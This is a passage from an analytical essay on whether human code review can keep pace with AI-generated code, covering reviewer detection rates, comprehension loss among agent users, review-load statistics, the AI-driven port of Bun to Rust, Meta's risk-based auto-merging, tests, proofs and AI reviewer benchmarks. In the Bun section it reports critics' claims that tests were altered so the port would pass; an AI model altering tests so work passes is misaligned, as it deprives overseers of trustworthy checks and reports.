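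Trying out the site wouldn't have revealed the problem, since agents could register, post and read messages just as they would have with the rules in place. Reading the web page's code might not have revealed it either, because a reader who knew Supabase would expect to find a public key there. They would have had to check the database's settings to notice that the rules were missing, which would have been quick for someone who knew to look.

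Schlicht's statement is only about who wrote Moltbook's code, so somebody may have looked through the code and missed the problem. One case also cannot show that vibe coding makes such failures more common, since developers were leaving databases open to the public long before language models wrote code.

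## How many flaws a careful reader finds

Reviewers missed flaws long before language models wrote any code, and their record with human code is the baseline for what we can expect of people who read a model's. The usual measure is the detection rate:

detection rate = flaws the reviewers found ÷ flaws the code contained.

Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real program, so researchers can either plant some and count how many the readers catch, or wait to see which faults turn up later in testing and use. The second method overstates the share of flaws that reviewers catch, because it leaves out those that nobody ever notices.

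### Formal inspections

Some of the highest detection rates come from the 1970s. In *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976), Michael Fagan of IBM described a much more thorough procedure than the light review Depierre considers normal today. The members of a team of about four, including the program's designer and the programmer who coded it, each studied the material alone, then met to go through every piece of the logic. A moderator kept the meeting to finding errors and left repairs for afterwards. Fagan limited sessions to two hours because most teams found fewer errors after that.

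The insurance company Aetna tried the method in 1975 on a 4,439-statement program in COBOL, a language for business software. Inspections of the design and the code together found 38 errors per thousand statements, and testing found another 8. Nobody found any more in six months of use, so by Fagan's count the inspections had caught 82% of the errors. In a case from systems programming, inspections found about two thirds of the errors reported during development.

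The 82% comes from a single program and from the man promoting the method. Six months of use also exposes some faults better than others. If a payroll program pays people the wrong amount, somebody will complain, but a security flaw may have no effect until an attacker finds it.

Still, the inspectors were good at noticing what was missing from a program, which looks very hard in the `open_safe` example. About half the errors they found at Aetna were logic errors, and most of those were omissions. Fagan had learned that people have to be taught or prompted to find errors, so he gave inspectors checklists with questions such as whether the program tests every default and every input value. Such a list helps readers notice omissions, which nothing on the page marks.

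The Aetna inspectors went well over Depierre's speed limit of 400 lines an hour on each of their two passes through the code. They prepared at 709 statements an hour and then went through the code together at 539. But the two passes combined work out at about 306 statements an hour, and between three and five people took part.

In a later experiment that compared three methods on the same program, people found more errors with Fagan's method than with the other two, but they found no more than half of the known errors with any of them. Other researchers got better results by training inspectors to understand code instead of teaching them the procedure. In one of these studies, customers found 90% fewer errors after release than with Fagan's method.

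### What ordinary reviewers notice and miss

Understanding is also central to Bacchelli and Bird's *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013). They observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft and classified hundreds of review comments. The main reason for reviewing code was to find defects, but reviews were less about defects than people expected. They did more to spread knowledge, keep the team aware of changes and suggest other ways to solve a problem.

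Many of the people Bacchelli and Bird interviewed said understanding the change was the main difficulty. Some looked only for obvious bugs when they reviewed a part of the program they didn't work on. One complained that reviewers point out formatting mistakes because those are easy to find, and leave the real mistakes in the code. The study doesn't give a detection rate, since review comments don't record the flaws that reviewers missed.

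Researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, including SQL injection, the main danger in Perry's database task. None found all seven. More experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so their apparent skill may partly have been a greater willingness to report code as vulnerable.

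*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger experiment that separates a lack of attention from a lack of knowledge. The researchers asked 146 people, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience, to review a change to a Java program for managing employees' holidays. The change was about 140 lines long, short enough to read properly in one sitting. The researchers told participants only that they were studying ways to improve code review.

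Each participant received one of two versions at random. In one, the program put an employee's ID straight into a database query, the textbook pattern for SQL injection. In the other, the program accepted an amount without checking its limits, so a user could benefit by entering a negative number. Both flaws come from trusting what the user typed, and both were fully visible in the change. After the first review, the researchers told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again.

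| Flaw | Readers | Found in the first review | Found only after the warning | Missed both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 (65%) | 13 (16%) | 15 (19%) |
| Unchecked amount | 66 | 14 (21%) | 7 (11%) | 45 (68%) |

(The paper's text gives 18% for the 14 people who found the unchecked amount at first, but its own counts come to 21%.)

The warning helped nearly half of the people who had missed the SQL injection. Most of them said they had needed a reminder to think about security. One explained, "At first I was looking mainly for good programming practices." The warning helped much less with the other flaw. More than two thirds of that group still didn't find it after reading the 145 lines a second time, knowing that something was wrong. Eight said they had mistaken a different bug, which the researchers had also planted, for the vulnerability. That bug was an ordinary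 mistake in handling an unusual case, and only 76 of the 146 participants found it.

So telling people to be careful works mainly for flaws they already know how to recognise. People who reviewed code more often, and people who said they thought about vulnerabilities when writing code, were more likely to find the vulnerability at first. Years of professional experience made no significant difference. If the habit of thinking about vulnerabilities comes from writing code, Bainbridge's worry about fading skills applies to reviewers too, but the correlation can't show where the habit comes from.

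These rates are probably higher than those in ordinary review. Braz and colleagues excluded anyone who skipped or skimmed the first review or admitted to not taking it seriously. The participants had also chosen to take part in a study of code review. On the other hand, they were reading a program they had never seen, and they could not ask colleagues or test it.

Reviewers may not think about security unless somebody mentions it. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked about 180 developers what they focus on when they review code, and only nine named security. After Braz and Bacchelli brought it up, 111 said they always considered it. Most respondents worked on software where security mattered.

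### Heartbleed and the "many eyes" claim

If one reader catches a flaw only some of the time, more readers should do better. Eric Raymond, a programmer who wrote influentially about open-source software, claimed that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". If every reader has the same chance p of noticing a flaw, and the readers miss things independently of each other, the chance that at least one of n readers notices is

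1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With the detection rates from the first review in Braz's experiment, three readers would be enough for a 95% chance of catching the SQL injection, but it would take 13 readers to have the same chance of catching the unchecked amount.

Both assumptions are doubtful. Readers with the same gap in their knowledge don't miss flaws independently, so the tenth reader may overlook the unchecked amount for the same reason as the first nine. And n is the number of people who read the code carefully, which for a public project can be far smaller than the number who could.

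Heartbleed became the standard example against the claim. It was a flaw in OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts connections for a large part of the web. Connected computers could exchange short "heartbeat" messages to confirm that the connection was still alive. The sender included some text and its length, and the receiver sent the text back. OpenSSL didn't check the stated length, so an attacker could send one character, claim to have sent tens of thousands, and get back whatever was next in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys.

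To catch this flaw, a reader had to notice that a check was missing. One of OpenSSL's developers had reviewed the change before it went into the shared code. Anyone could then read it, but *Human factors in secure software development* (D'Amico and Horn, 2018) reports that the flaw took two years to detect and cites an estimate that it affected 500,000 web servers.

Defenders of the claim reply that readers did eventually find the flaw. Neel Mehta, a security researcher at Google, reported it in 2014 and is said to have found it by going through the source code line by line, which he could not have done if OpenSSL had been closed source. Engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon discovered it independently while improving a security testing tool.

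That is a good reason to publish code but a weak reason to rely on the public to read it. Attackers had the same two years to find the flaw. Finding it also took a specialist looking for vulnerabilities, while the many more programmers who used the library had little reason to open that file. One of the two discoveries came from work on a tool rather than from someone setting out to read the code.

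Evidence from other public projects is mixed. ServerWatch's *Do More Eyeballs Mean More Secure Code?* reports that the security company Fortify found notable vulnerabilities in all 11 open-source packages it examined, though Fortify used its own analysis software for such work and had an interest in the result. Braz and colleagues cite a study of more than 3,000 open-source projects which concluded that code review reduces security bugs. Several studies they mention found that more reviewers made software more secure, but a study of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, contradicted them. Another study of Chromium found that only about 1% of review comments concerned possible security flaws.

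### What changes when a model is the author

All of these rates come from people reading code that other people wrote, and as Depierre points out, they may not carry over to an assistant's code. The most direct test would be to give reviewers identical code and tell half of them that a colleague wrote it and the other half that a model did. That would isolate the effect of the label, but the rates might change for at least three other reasons.

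Fagan's inspectors had the author in the room. The coder usually explained the work to the team, who found the errors during that explanation. An author can say which cases they considered, and if the answer is hesitant, the team knows where to look more closely. A reviewer can also ask an agent to explain its code, but then has to check the explanation as well. Fagan also had teams study which kinds of error recent inspections had found, so that they would know what to look for. Reviewers could study a model's errors in the same way, but they would have to start again whenever a new model made different mistakes.

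The style of the code may also mislead people. A colleague who hasn't understood a problem often writes code with confused names or tangled special cases, which makes reviewers slow down. A model can make a serious mistake in tidy code with sensible names and comments. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 51% of respondents had trouble spotting problems in plausible-looking code, and 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they hadn't written.

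The third reason is that when an agent writes the code, the person who asked for it may start reading with no more understanding of the details than an outsider. In ordinary review, at least the author has worked through the problem before anyone else sees the result.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested how much understanding people lose this way. They had 54 computer science students build a browser game called zic-zac-zoe, a five-by-five variant of noughts and crosses. Each player places two symbols per turn and wins by filling a row or column. The researchers randomly gave half the students an agent that edited their files directly and showed its changes as diffs. The other half had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both systems used GPT-4.1,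 an OpenAI model that was already old by 2026.

The students had 50 minutes and didn't know what would come next. First they answered 12 questions about their own code, which they could now see only in short extracts. Some questions tested memory, such as which functions their program contained. Others asked what a piece of code was for, or how the page would behave if that code were changed in a certain way. A language model wrote the questions for each student's program, and the researchers reviewed them all by hand.

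Then everyone had 20 minutes to extend their game with only the chatbot to help. They had to add a rule that taking all four corners wins, colour the two players' symbols differently and add a reset button.

Students with the agent finished the first task faster and met more of its requirements, but they did much worse on the questions. Balepur and colleagues report the gap as a Cohen's d of more than 0.8, where

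d = difference between the two averages ÷ standard deviation of the scores.

If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.8 means the average student in the chatbot group understood their code better than about 79% of students in the agent group.

On the extension, the agent group kept only a slight advantage, and among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. Balepur and colleagues explain this as two effects that nearly cancelled out. The agent gave its users better code to build on, but they understood it less well and so found it harder to change. Their regressions support this. The type of assistant and the students' background knowledge explained only about 5% of the variation in performance on the extension. Adding the quality of the first version and the comprehension score raised that to 34%.

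A working program was weak evidence that its owner understood it. The quality of the first version hardly helped to predict comprehension, and the gap between the groups remained after the researchers controlled for that quality. Some students said they saw no need to review the agent's changes because they could try out the game. That is a reasonable way to check whether the game works, but it doesn't teach students how the code works.

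#### What this implies for finding flaws

In the experiment, Balepur and colleagues measured understanding, the second of the four steps from reading to oversight. They didn't ask anyone to find a planted flaw. They also tested people mostly from memory. People unsurprisingly remember functions they typed better than functions they glanced at, but a reviewer has the code on the screen and can look them up.

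The agent group did worse on three of the four kinds of question, all except those about how the page would behave if the code changed. Reviewers most need the ability to work out what code will do, so the group's ability to review code may have suffered less than the overall scores suggest. But each student answered only a few questions of that kind, so the study could have missed a real difference.

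The researchers also compared comprehension among agent users who handled its changes differently:

| How they handled the agent's changes | Students | Average comprehension | Score on the background quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent the next prompt, which accepted the changes automatically | 6 | 62% | 60% |
| Edited or rejected them | 15 | 66% | 68% |
| Accepted everything at once | 20 | 66% | 67% |
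| Accepted each file separately | 7 | 78% | 71% |

Some students appear in more than one row. The students who went through the changes file by file understood the most, but there were only seven of them, and they already knew more about web programming. Even they didn't reach the average of the students who had written the code themselves. Balepur and colleagues suggest that reviewing in its current form may never replace writing as a way to understand code.

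Asking the agent for explanations didn't obviously help either. The six students who did so averaged 64% on the questions, compared with 65% for those who just copied the task's requirements into their prompts. They may have asked because they were already confused. Students who told the agent which pieces of code to use averaged 74%, perhaps because they had to work out part of the solution before writing the prompt.

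The style of the code seemed to matter. Students understood more when the agent's JavaScript was shorter and had a smaller share of comments. Yet several praised the comments for showing them where to add new features, which comments can do without showing whether the code is correct. One of these students said that not having fully reviewed the code "made it much harder to understand everything".

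These comparisons are exploratory, and all the participants were students working on a small game. Professionals who have maintained a program for years already understand it, and they won't lose that understanding by using an agent for an afternoon. But students with stronger backgrounds understood their code better in both groups, while the agent let weaker students hand in first versions as good as those of stronger students. So a maintainer who accepts code from strangers can't infer from a good change that the contributor understands it. Asking contributors to explain their changes, as the Linux kernel does, tests their understanding more directly.

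## Whether reading can keep pace with the volume of code

Depierre objected to human review because developers who produce several times as much code run out of time to read it. In 2026, researchers at several large companies published figures that help test this claim.

### How much more code there is

At Meta, the average change that a person merged contained 105.9% more lines than a year earlier, and each developer submitted 51% more changes a month, as Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*. They attribute more than 80% of the growth in changes to AI agents. If both averages describe the same set of changes, a developer's monthly output in lines grew to

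2.059 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1 times

what it had been. The share of changes that someone reviewed within 24 hours fell, though the paper's text doesn't say by how much. In some large groups, thousands of changes were waiting for review. Adams and colleagues cite these trends to justify an automated review system they had built, so they had a reason to stress them, but the growth they describe is close to what outside researchers found at another company.

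In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year, measured in merged pull requests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer's monthly pull requests more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to cover.

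| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median length of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

People at the company still did more reviewing than before. If the percentages and the total cover the same months, the number of pull requests a person reviewed rose about 2.4 times, while the number nobody reviewed rose about nine times because it started so low.

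Reviewers also commented on a smaller share of pull requests. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This doesn't prove that people stopped reading, since a reviewer can read a sound change carefully and have nothing to say. But if they had read the additional changes with the same care, they would probably have commented on more of them.

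The company paid for AI tools without limits and encouraged people to use them, so He and colleagues treat it as close to a best case for gains in output. But its use of AI was not that unusual among technology companies. By April 2026 it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored, and Google said that month that AI generated 75% of its new code, according to a report cited in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026).

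### What the flat revert rate shows

If people read less of the code, more faults should get through. But at the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change declined slightly. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems right for faults that break something visible within days, because developers usually undo such changes quickly.

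It is much weaker evidence about security flaws. These can go unnoticed for years, as Heartbleed did, and He's data end ten months after the company set its target.

Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones. As a rough check, they looked at the one or two weeks after developers merged an AI-authored change, and found the developers no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. They lacked data on which files each change touched, so they call this result suggestive.

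A revert rate is also a proportion. Reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times, so users may have encountered more broken changes even though a smaller share of changes was broken.

The merge rate is even less informative. He et al. describe it as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. They point out that a stable merge rate is weak evidence about quality once review has become more lenient or automatic.

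Reverts may also have stayed flat because the lost reviews had not been catching many serious faults, in which case the company had little protection from review to lose. Even before the change, more than half of the reviewed pull requests had received only a silent approval. He's figures can't distinguish this explanation from a loss of protection that has yet to show.

Reviewers also gave the AI's work some scrutiny. After adjusting for size, AI-authored pull requests received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge than other pull requests by the same author in the same month.

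### How many hours the reading would take

Sandoval and colleagues recorded how long they took to audit the programs in their experiment, which gives a rough speed for careful reading. A panel of three spent about 22 hours, or 66 person-hours, on the 58 student programs and the five that the model had written alone. The programs averaged 280.9 lines with the assistant and 247.5 without it, so about 264 overall. Counting only the students' programs, the speed was

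58 × 264 ÷ 66 ≈ 232 lines per person-hour.

If the five other programs were about as long, the figure was closer to 250. Sandoval and colleagues wrote that this kind of analysis "does not scale well".

For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build coding agents. One said that a week's commits used to contain a few hundred lines and now contained 10,000 or 20,000. "There is really no way to read it", the developer said, adding that people had started to give up.

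The time needed for that much code depends on how fast people read:

| Reading speed | 10,000 lines | 20,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| 230 lines an hour, from Sandoval's audit in person-hours | 43 hours | 87 hours |
| 400 lines an hour, Depierre's limit for finding defects | 25 hours | 50 hours |
| 700 lines an hour, the pace of Sandoval's panel as a group | 14 hours | 29 hours |

The first row gives the combined time three people would spend examining every line. One person reading alone at the panel's pace would need a third of that time, but would lose the benefit of the other two readers.

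A security audit is slower than ordinary review, and Sandoval's panel annotated every security bug it found. Ordinary changes also contain lines that need little attention, such as code moved from one file to another. On the other hand, the panel's members read solutions to the same 11 functions repeatedly, so they didn't have to work out a new program each time.

The quote from Lyu's interview doesn't make clear whether one person or a whole team produced the 10,000 to 20,000 lines. Five people splitting 10,000 lines could each read their share in five hours at Depierre's speed. One developer reading everything alone would need a large part of the week, even at the fastest speed in the table.

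Another of Lyu's interviewees, whose figure was clearly for one person, had written no code by hand for six months but had probably submitted more than 100,000 lines. That is about 3,800 lines a week, which someone could read in under ten hours at 400 lines an hour. It is also just under Depierre's estimate of 800 lines a day, or 4,000 in a five-day week. So even when a model writes all of a developer's code, one person could still read it properly if they had about ten hours a week to do so.

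At the other extreme, one interviewee's organisation had gone from about four million lines of AI-generated code a year to a projected 15 million a month. Reading 15 million lines at Depierre's speed would take 37,500 hours, which would require nearly 1,100 people each reading for eight hours a week.

These calculations count only reading time. The median pull request at He's company has 61 lines and would take about nine minutes to read at 400 lines an hour, which seems manageable even at 44 a month. But the longest pull requests take much longer, and a reviewer has to understand the surrounding code to make sense of even a 61-line change.

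### What reviewers say about the load

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at Microsoft, most of them chosen because they reviewed a lot of code, and then surveyed 2,590 others. The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review. At Depierre's speed, a developer could review 2,400 to 4,000 lines in that time.

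Respondents who had worked before AI-assisted programming were more likely to say that keeping up with reviews had become harder (56%) than easier (22%). The survey also asked how often particular problems occurred, and whether they had become more or less common:

| Problem | At least half the time | More common | Less common |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
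| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
| The reviewer found problems the author should have caught | 31% | 35% | 28% |
| Someone merged the change before the reviewer got to it | 15% | 19% | 14% |

The differences in the last two rows are not statistically significant. Only about 9% of those invited responded, and people who were struggling with reviews may have been more likely to respond. But Wu and colleagues got a similar answer from a different group, in which 140 of 202 users of coding agents agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up.

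#### Authors who have not read their own code

Several of Newman's interviewees complained that code authors left the reading to them. One said, "people these days, they don't look at the code they're producing". When this reviewer asked why a change did something, the author would say that the AI had done it and they had left it that way. Another described coaching an author's agent through review comments while the author only passed messages back and forth.

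The extra time matters less than the possibility that a reviewer who expects to be the second person to read the code is the first. One interviewee said they used to review less rigorously when a colleague was known to write code that worked, but now every pull request needed the scrutiny they would give an intern's. Such a reviewer has more changes to read and has to read each one more closely.

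The survey supports only part of the complaint. Respondents said that authors who couldn't explain their changes had become more common, but also that authors ignored review comments less often than before. The interviewees mostly had unusually heavy review loads, and many worked on old code that AI tools handle badly, so they may have seen more problems than most reviewers do. Newman and colleagues also relied on reviewers' impressions and didn't ask authors whether they had read their own code.

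#### Reading for something else

Many reviewers have adapted by focusing more on higher-level matters such as design and intent. In the survey, 71% said their reviews had shifted this way, and 14% disagreed. Some interviewees welcomed the change because AI tools had already dealt with the smaller problems. Others had too many pull requests to check the details. Using AI to help with reviews was not associated with less difficulty keeping up.

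Questions about design can be the best use of an experienced reviewer's time, but they are less likely to expose a low-level flaw like the one in `open_safe`.

Fatigue also limits how much code people can review, and the calculations of reading time don't account for it. In the survey, 56% found review more mentally draining than before, and 53% had less patience and focus for it. One interviewee, who had been trying to stay in full control, "no longer had patience to sit and read line by line". People in that state will find fewer problems in their tenth hour of review in a week than in their first.

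### The port of Bun

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and memory mistakes had caused many bugs. In May 2026 he used Claude to translate it into Rust, whose compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program can run. The result also advertised a product of his employer, Anthropic, which had bought Bun in December 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that he works there and used a pre-release version of one of the company's models.

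Bun's original Zig code had 535,496 lines. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Sumner set up four groups of 16 Claude agents, which rewrote it all in about two days. Two AI reviews checked every commit for faults. The new code didn't compile at first, and Claude spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 errors. The project took 11 days and cost $165,000. Root.cz's *JavaScriptový runtime Bun byl přepsán ze Zigu do Rustu za 11 dní* reports that it produced about 780,000 lines of Rust.

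Reading the code at 400 lines an hour would take 1,950 hours, close to a year of full-time work. Ten people reading for eight hours on each of the 11 days would have covered less than half of it. Sumner can't have read more than a small part before the merge.

In passages that Willison (2026) quotes, Sumner says he spent most of the 11 days monitoring the agents, "manually reading the outputs to check for issues and bugs", and telling Claude to change the process when something was wrong. He was inspecting how the agents worked and correcting the causes of mistakes, which can improve thousands of lines at once but is different from inspecting the lines themselves.

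For the code itself, Sumner relied largely on tests. Bun's existing test suite had a million assertions, or individual checks of what the program does, and it didn't depend on the language Bun was written in, so the team could run it against the Rust version. He also kept the new code close to the old so that people could compare the two.

The port was unusually well suited to this approach because the old program showed what the new one should do, and much of the evidence existed before the model wrote any code. A team that generates a new product has neither advantage. Even for a port, matching the original is a limited goal, because a faithful translation keeps the original's logic errors. Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, writes in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) that code quality had been his main problem with Bun for years, though Zig had just lost Bun as one of its best-known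 users.

In May, Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reported critics' claims that some tests had been altered so that the Rust version of Bun would pass, and that users were finding faults the Zig version didn't have. Bun's developers said that the existing tests passed on every supported platform and that the port had fixed several memory leaks.

The program does work well enough for wide use. Sumner said that Claude Code had run on the Rust version since 17 June and that "barely anyone noticed". In *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, Willison (2026) reports finding the names of 563 Rust files inside his own copy of Claude Code. This is good evidence that the port didn't break the features Claude Code needs. It is weaker evidence about features that Claude Code doesn't use, or about flaws that only an attacker would look for.

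The public release took much longer than the port. Lockwood (2026) noted in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* that there was still no tagged release on 27 July, more than ten weeks after the merge. Over the previous 18 days, open pull requests from the project's bot had risen from 1,277 to 2,475, a net gain of about 67 a day. By mid-August the project had more than 5,000 open pull requests and no stable release, according to Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*. The bot had made 15,800 commits in a month, and Sumner had made 790. Both writers are critical of the project, and the backlog may include pull requests that are abandoned or waiting for automatic tests rather than for a reader. Still, the bot was making over 500 commits a day, so one person reading them all in an eight-hour day would have less than a minute for each.

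### Writing less, slowing down or reading by risk

Teams can do something about the imbalance. Reading keeps pace as long as

lines generated × share that needs careful reading ≤ hours available × lines read per hour.

A developer who can carefully read 400 lines of code an hour and has eight hours a week to do it can cover 32% of 10,000 new lines a week, or 16% of 20,000. A team can try to change the amount of new code, the time spent reading, the reading speed, or the share that is read carefully.

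**Smaller changes.** Splitting one large pull request into five lets a reviewer follow one purpose at a time, though the number of lines stays the same. Only 18% of Newman's respondents had used or seen a rule that blocks pull requests above a certain size or complexity, and 11% of all respondents ranked it among the two most helpful measures. About six in ten of those with experience of the rule therefore ranked it that highly, nearly the same rate as for the most popular measure, which was having authors review their own work first. Newman and colleagues caution that these are opinions, and they didn't measure whether the measures help.

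A team can also ask for less code. One of Lyu's interviewees found the same 1,000 lines in two places because the agent had added a new version without removing the old one. Readers then had to understand both, and deleting the duplicate would save them more time than reading faster.

If authors must read and understand a change before they submit it, as the Linux kernel requires, they can't submit code faster than they can read it. Slowing generation to that pace is the most direct answer to Depierre, but it gives up part of the speed that companies are paying for. It also needs support from managers, some of whom set targets that don't reward time spent reading. One of Newman's interviewees said they had to merge three pull requests a week for performance reviews, and the chief technology officer at He's company chose merged pull requests as the measure of success.

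Of Newman's respondents, 34% were already spending more of their own time on review, and 31% had seen their organisation assign more people or hours to it. This works up to a point, but at He's company the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half.

Most reviewers already choose informally what to read closely. In Newman's survey, 57% were selective about what they paid attention to in a pull request, and 36% judged how risky a change was before deciding how closely to read it.

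Meta has automated the decision about whether a person must read a change. A model scores each change by how likely it is to cause a failure in the live service. For AI-generated changes from sources with a good record, the safest half can be merged without a human reader if they also pass automatic checks, including an AI review. The share is the safest fifth for most other automated sources and, by default, the safest 5% for changes written by people. Sources also have daily limits on how many changes can be merged this way, which for some are as high as 2,000. The system has merged more than 331,000 changes.

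Adams and colleagues report that changes the system handled caused incidents at one fiftieth the rate of other changes, and developers reverted them a third as often. The system picks changes because they look safe, so they should do better than the rest no matter who reviews them. The comparison suggests that the selection works, but it doesn't show that people would have found no problems in those changes.

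A risk score can help reviewers catch many more harmful changes in the same reading time. Adams and colleagues give the example of a score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that would cause incidents. A flagged change would then be about 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one. The score would still rate the other 40% of harmful changes as safer.

Such a score is also limited by the record of harm it is based on. A model trained mainly to predict incidents is unlikely to rank a function like `open_safe` as dangerous, because the function may cause no incidents for years. Meta's AI reviewer is also supposed to look for security flaws, and it may be the only check for them in changes that no person reads.

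## Whether tests, AI reviewers and approval prompts can replace reading

Meta has merged hundreds of thousands of changes without a human reviewer, and StrongDM's software factory has no human reviewers. Teams that work this way rely on other checks to find the faults a reader might have found. Such a check can count as oversight only if it completes much the same four steps as a reader. It must run on the code, examine the property that matters and flag the flaw, and then someone must act on the result or have already set a rule that blocks the change automatically.

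### Tests

A test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the one its author expected. Passing shows that the program behaved as expected on that input. It shows little about untested inputs, and a function like `open_safe` accepts more inputs than anyone could test.

Within that limit, tests do some things better than readers. Readers get tired, but a team can rerun thousands of tests after every change. Wang and colleagues see value in tests that record a requirement once, so that nobody has to check it by hand again.

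A change can pass its tests and be wrong. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 27% of reviewers said they came across subtly incorrect code at least half the time. Forty percent said this had become more common since AI-assisted programming, while 26% said it had become less common. One interviewee described a fix that solved the original problem but introduced a fault in how people view their mail. The team noticed the fault only after merging the fix.

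Tests are weaker evidence when the same model writes them and the code. Wang and colleagues point out that developers rarely write tests before they prompt an AI tool, so the model produces both together. The chance that a flaw gets past the tests is

P(flaw gets through) = P(code has the flaw) × P(tests miss it, if the code has it).

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model fails to handle symbolic links in 20% of the file-handling programs it writes. If someone else writes the tests and forgets links half the time, 10% of the programs ship with the flaw. If the model writes the tests too, whatever made it leave links out of the code will probably make it leave them out of the tests. If that happens for 95% of the flawed programs, 19% of all the programs ship with the flaw, almost as many as with no tests.

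Generated tests can also preserve a mistake. A model that writes tests to match the original `open_safe` might include one that expects the function to open `/safedir/latest`, the link to the list of accounts. The test would pass until someone repaired the function, and would then fail. Ferris and Bonilla cite research which found that language models write tests that are less accurate and detect fewer bugs when the prompt contains incorrect code.

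Teams can check their tests by breaking the program on purpose. Someone could swap the repaired `open_safe` for the original, and if every test still passes, the tests don't cover the flaw. The healthcare operator in Ferris and Bonilla's study used this method and explained, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." But people can only plant faults they have thought of. Tools can plant faults automatically by making small changes to existing code, but they can't remove a check that nobody wrote.

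Tests count as oversight of the behaviour they cover, provided that a failing test stops the change. A team that stops reading the code because the tests pass has no oversight of anything they don't cover.

### Specifications and proofs

A proof can cover every input. Someone writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. A person or a model then writes a mathematical proof that the program meets the specification, and software called a proof checker verifies each step. If the checker accepts the proof, nobody has to read it or trust whoever wrote it.

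A specification for `open_safe` might say:

For every path p, if `open_safe(p)` opens a file, that file's real location is inside `/safedir`.

A proof of this would rule out the dots, the symbolic link and the neighbouring folder, along with any other route nobody had thought to test. But a function that refuses every request also meets this specification, so it must also state that the function opens the files inside the folder.

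Small differences in wording matter. Suppose the specification instead said that the function opens a file only if the requested path begins with `/safedir`. Many readers would think this was the same requirement, but the original four-line function meets it, so a proof checker would accept a proof that the flawed code is correct.

Someone who understands file paths therefore still has to read the specification. This can be a much better use of their time than reading diffs, because a specification may be shorter than the code and needn't change each time an agent rewrites the function. They also have to read the proof's assumptions. A proof about `open_safe` might assume that nobody alters the folders while the function runs, and the guarantee doesn't hold if an attacker can alter them.

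If a model writes the specification and nobody reads it, the team has the same problem as with generated tests. Some requests, such as Ferris and Bonilla's example of "a pretty website", are too vague to prove anything about. Where a precise specification is possible, a proof can replace reading the code for the properties it covers, but a person must then read and understand the specification and notice what it leaves out.

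### How many bugs AI reviewers find

Many organisations already have models review code. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering leaders, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, and 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that those agents had written (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents...*). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

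Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, measured how many known bugs AI reviewers find. They collected 1,000 past changes from 98 open-source projects. Each change had introduced a bug that someone later confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the change was merged, and people discovered the rest only afterwards. The researchers gave each AI reviewer the project as it stood at the time, without mentioning that there was a bug. Three language models judged whether any of the reviewer's top five findings matched the known bug.

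| AI reviewer | Bugs that people caught before merging | Bugs that people found only afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 54.7% | 33.4% |

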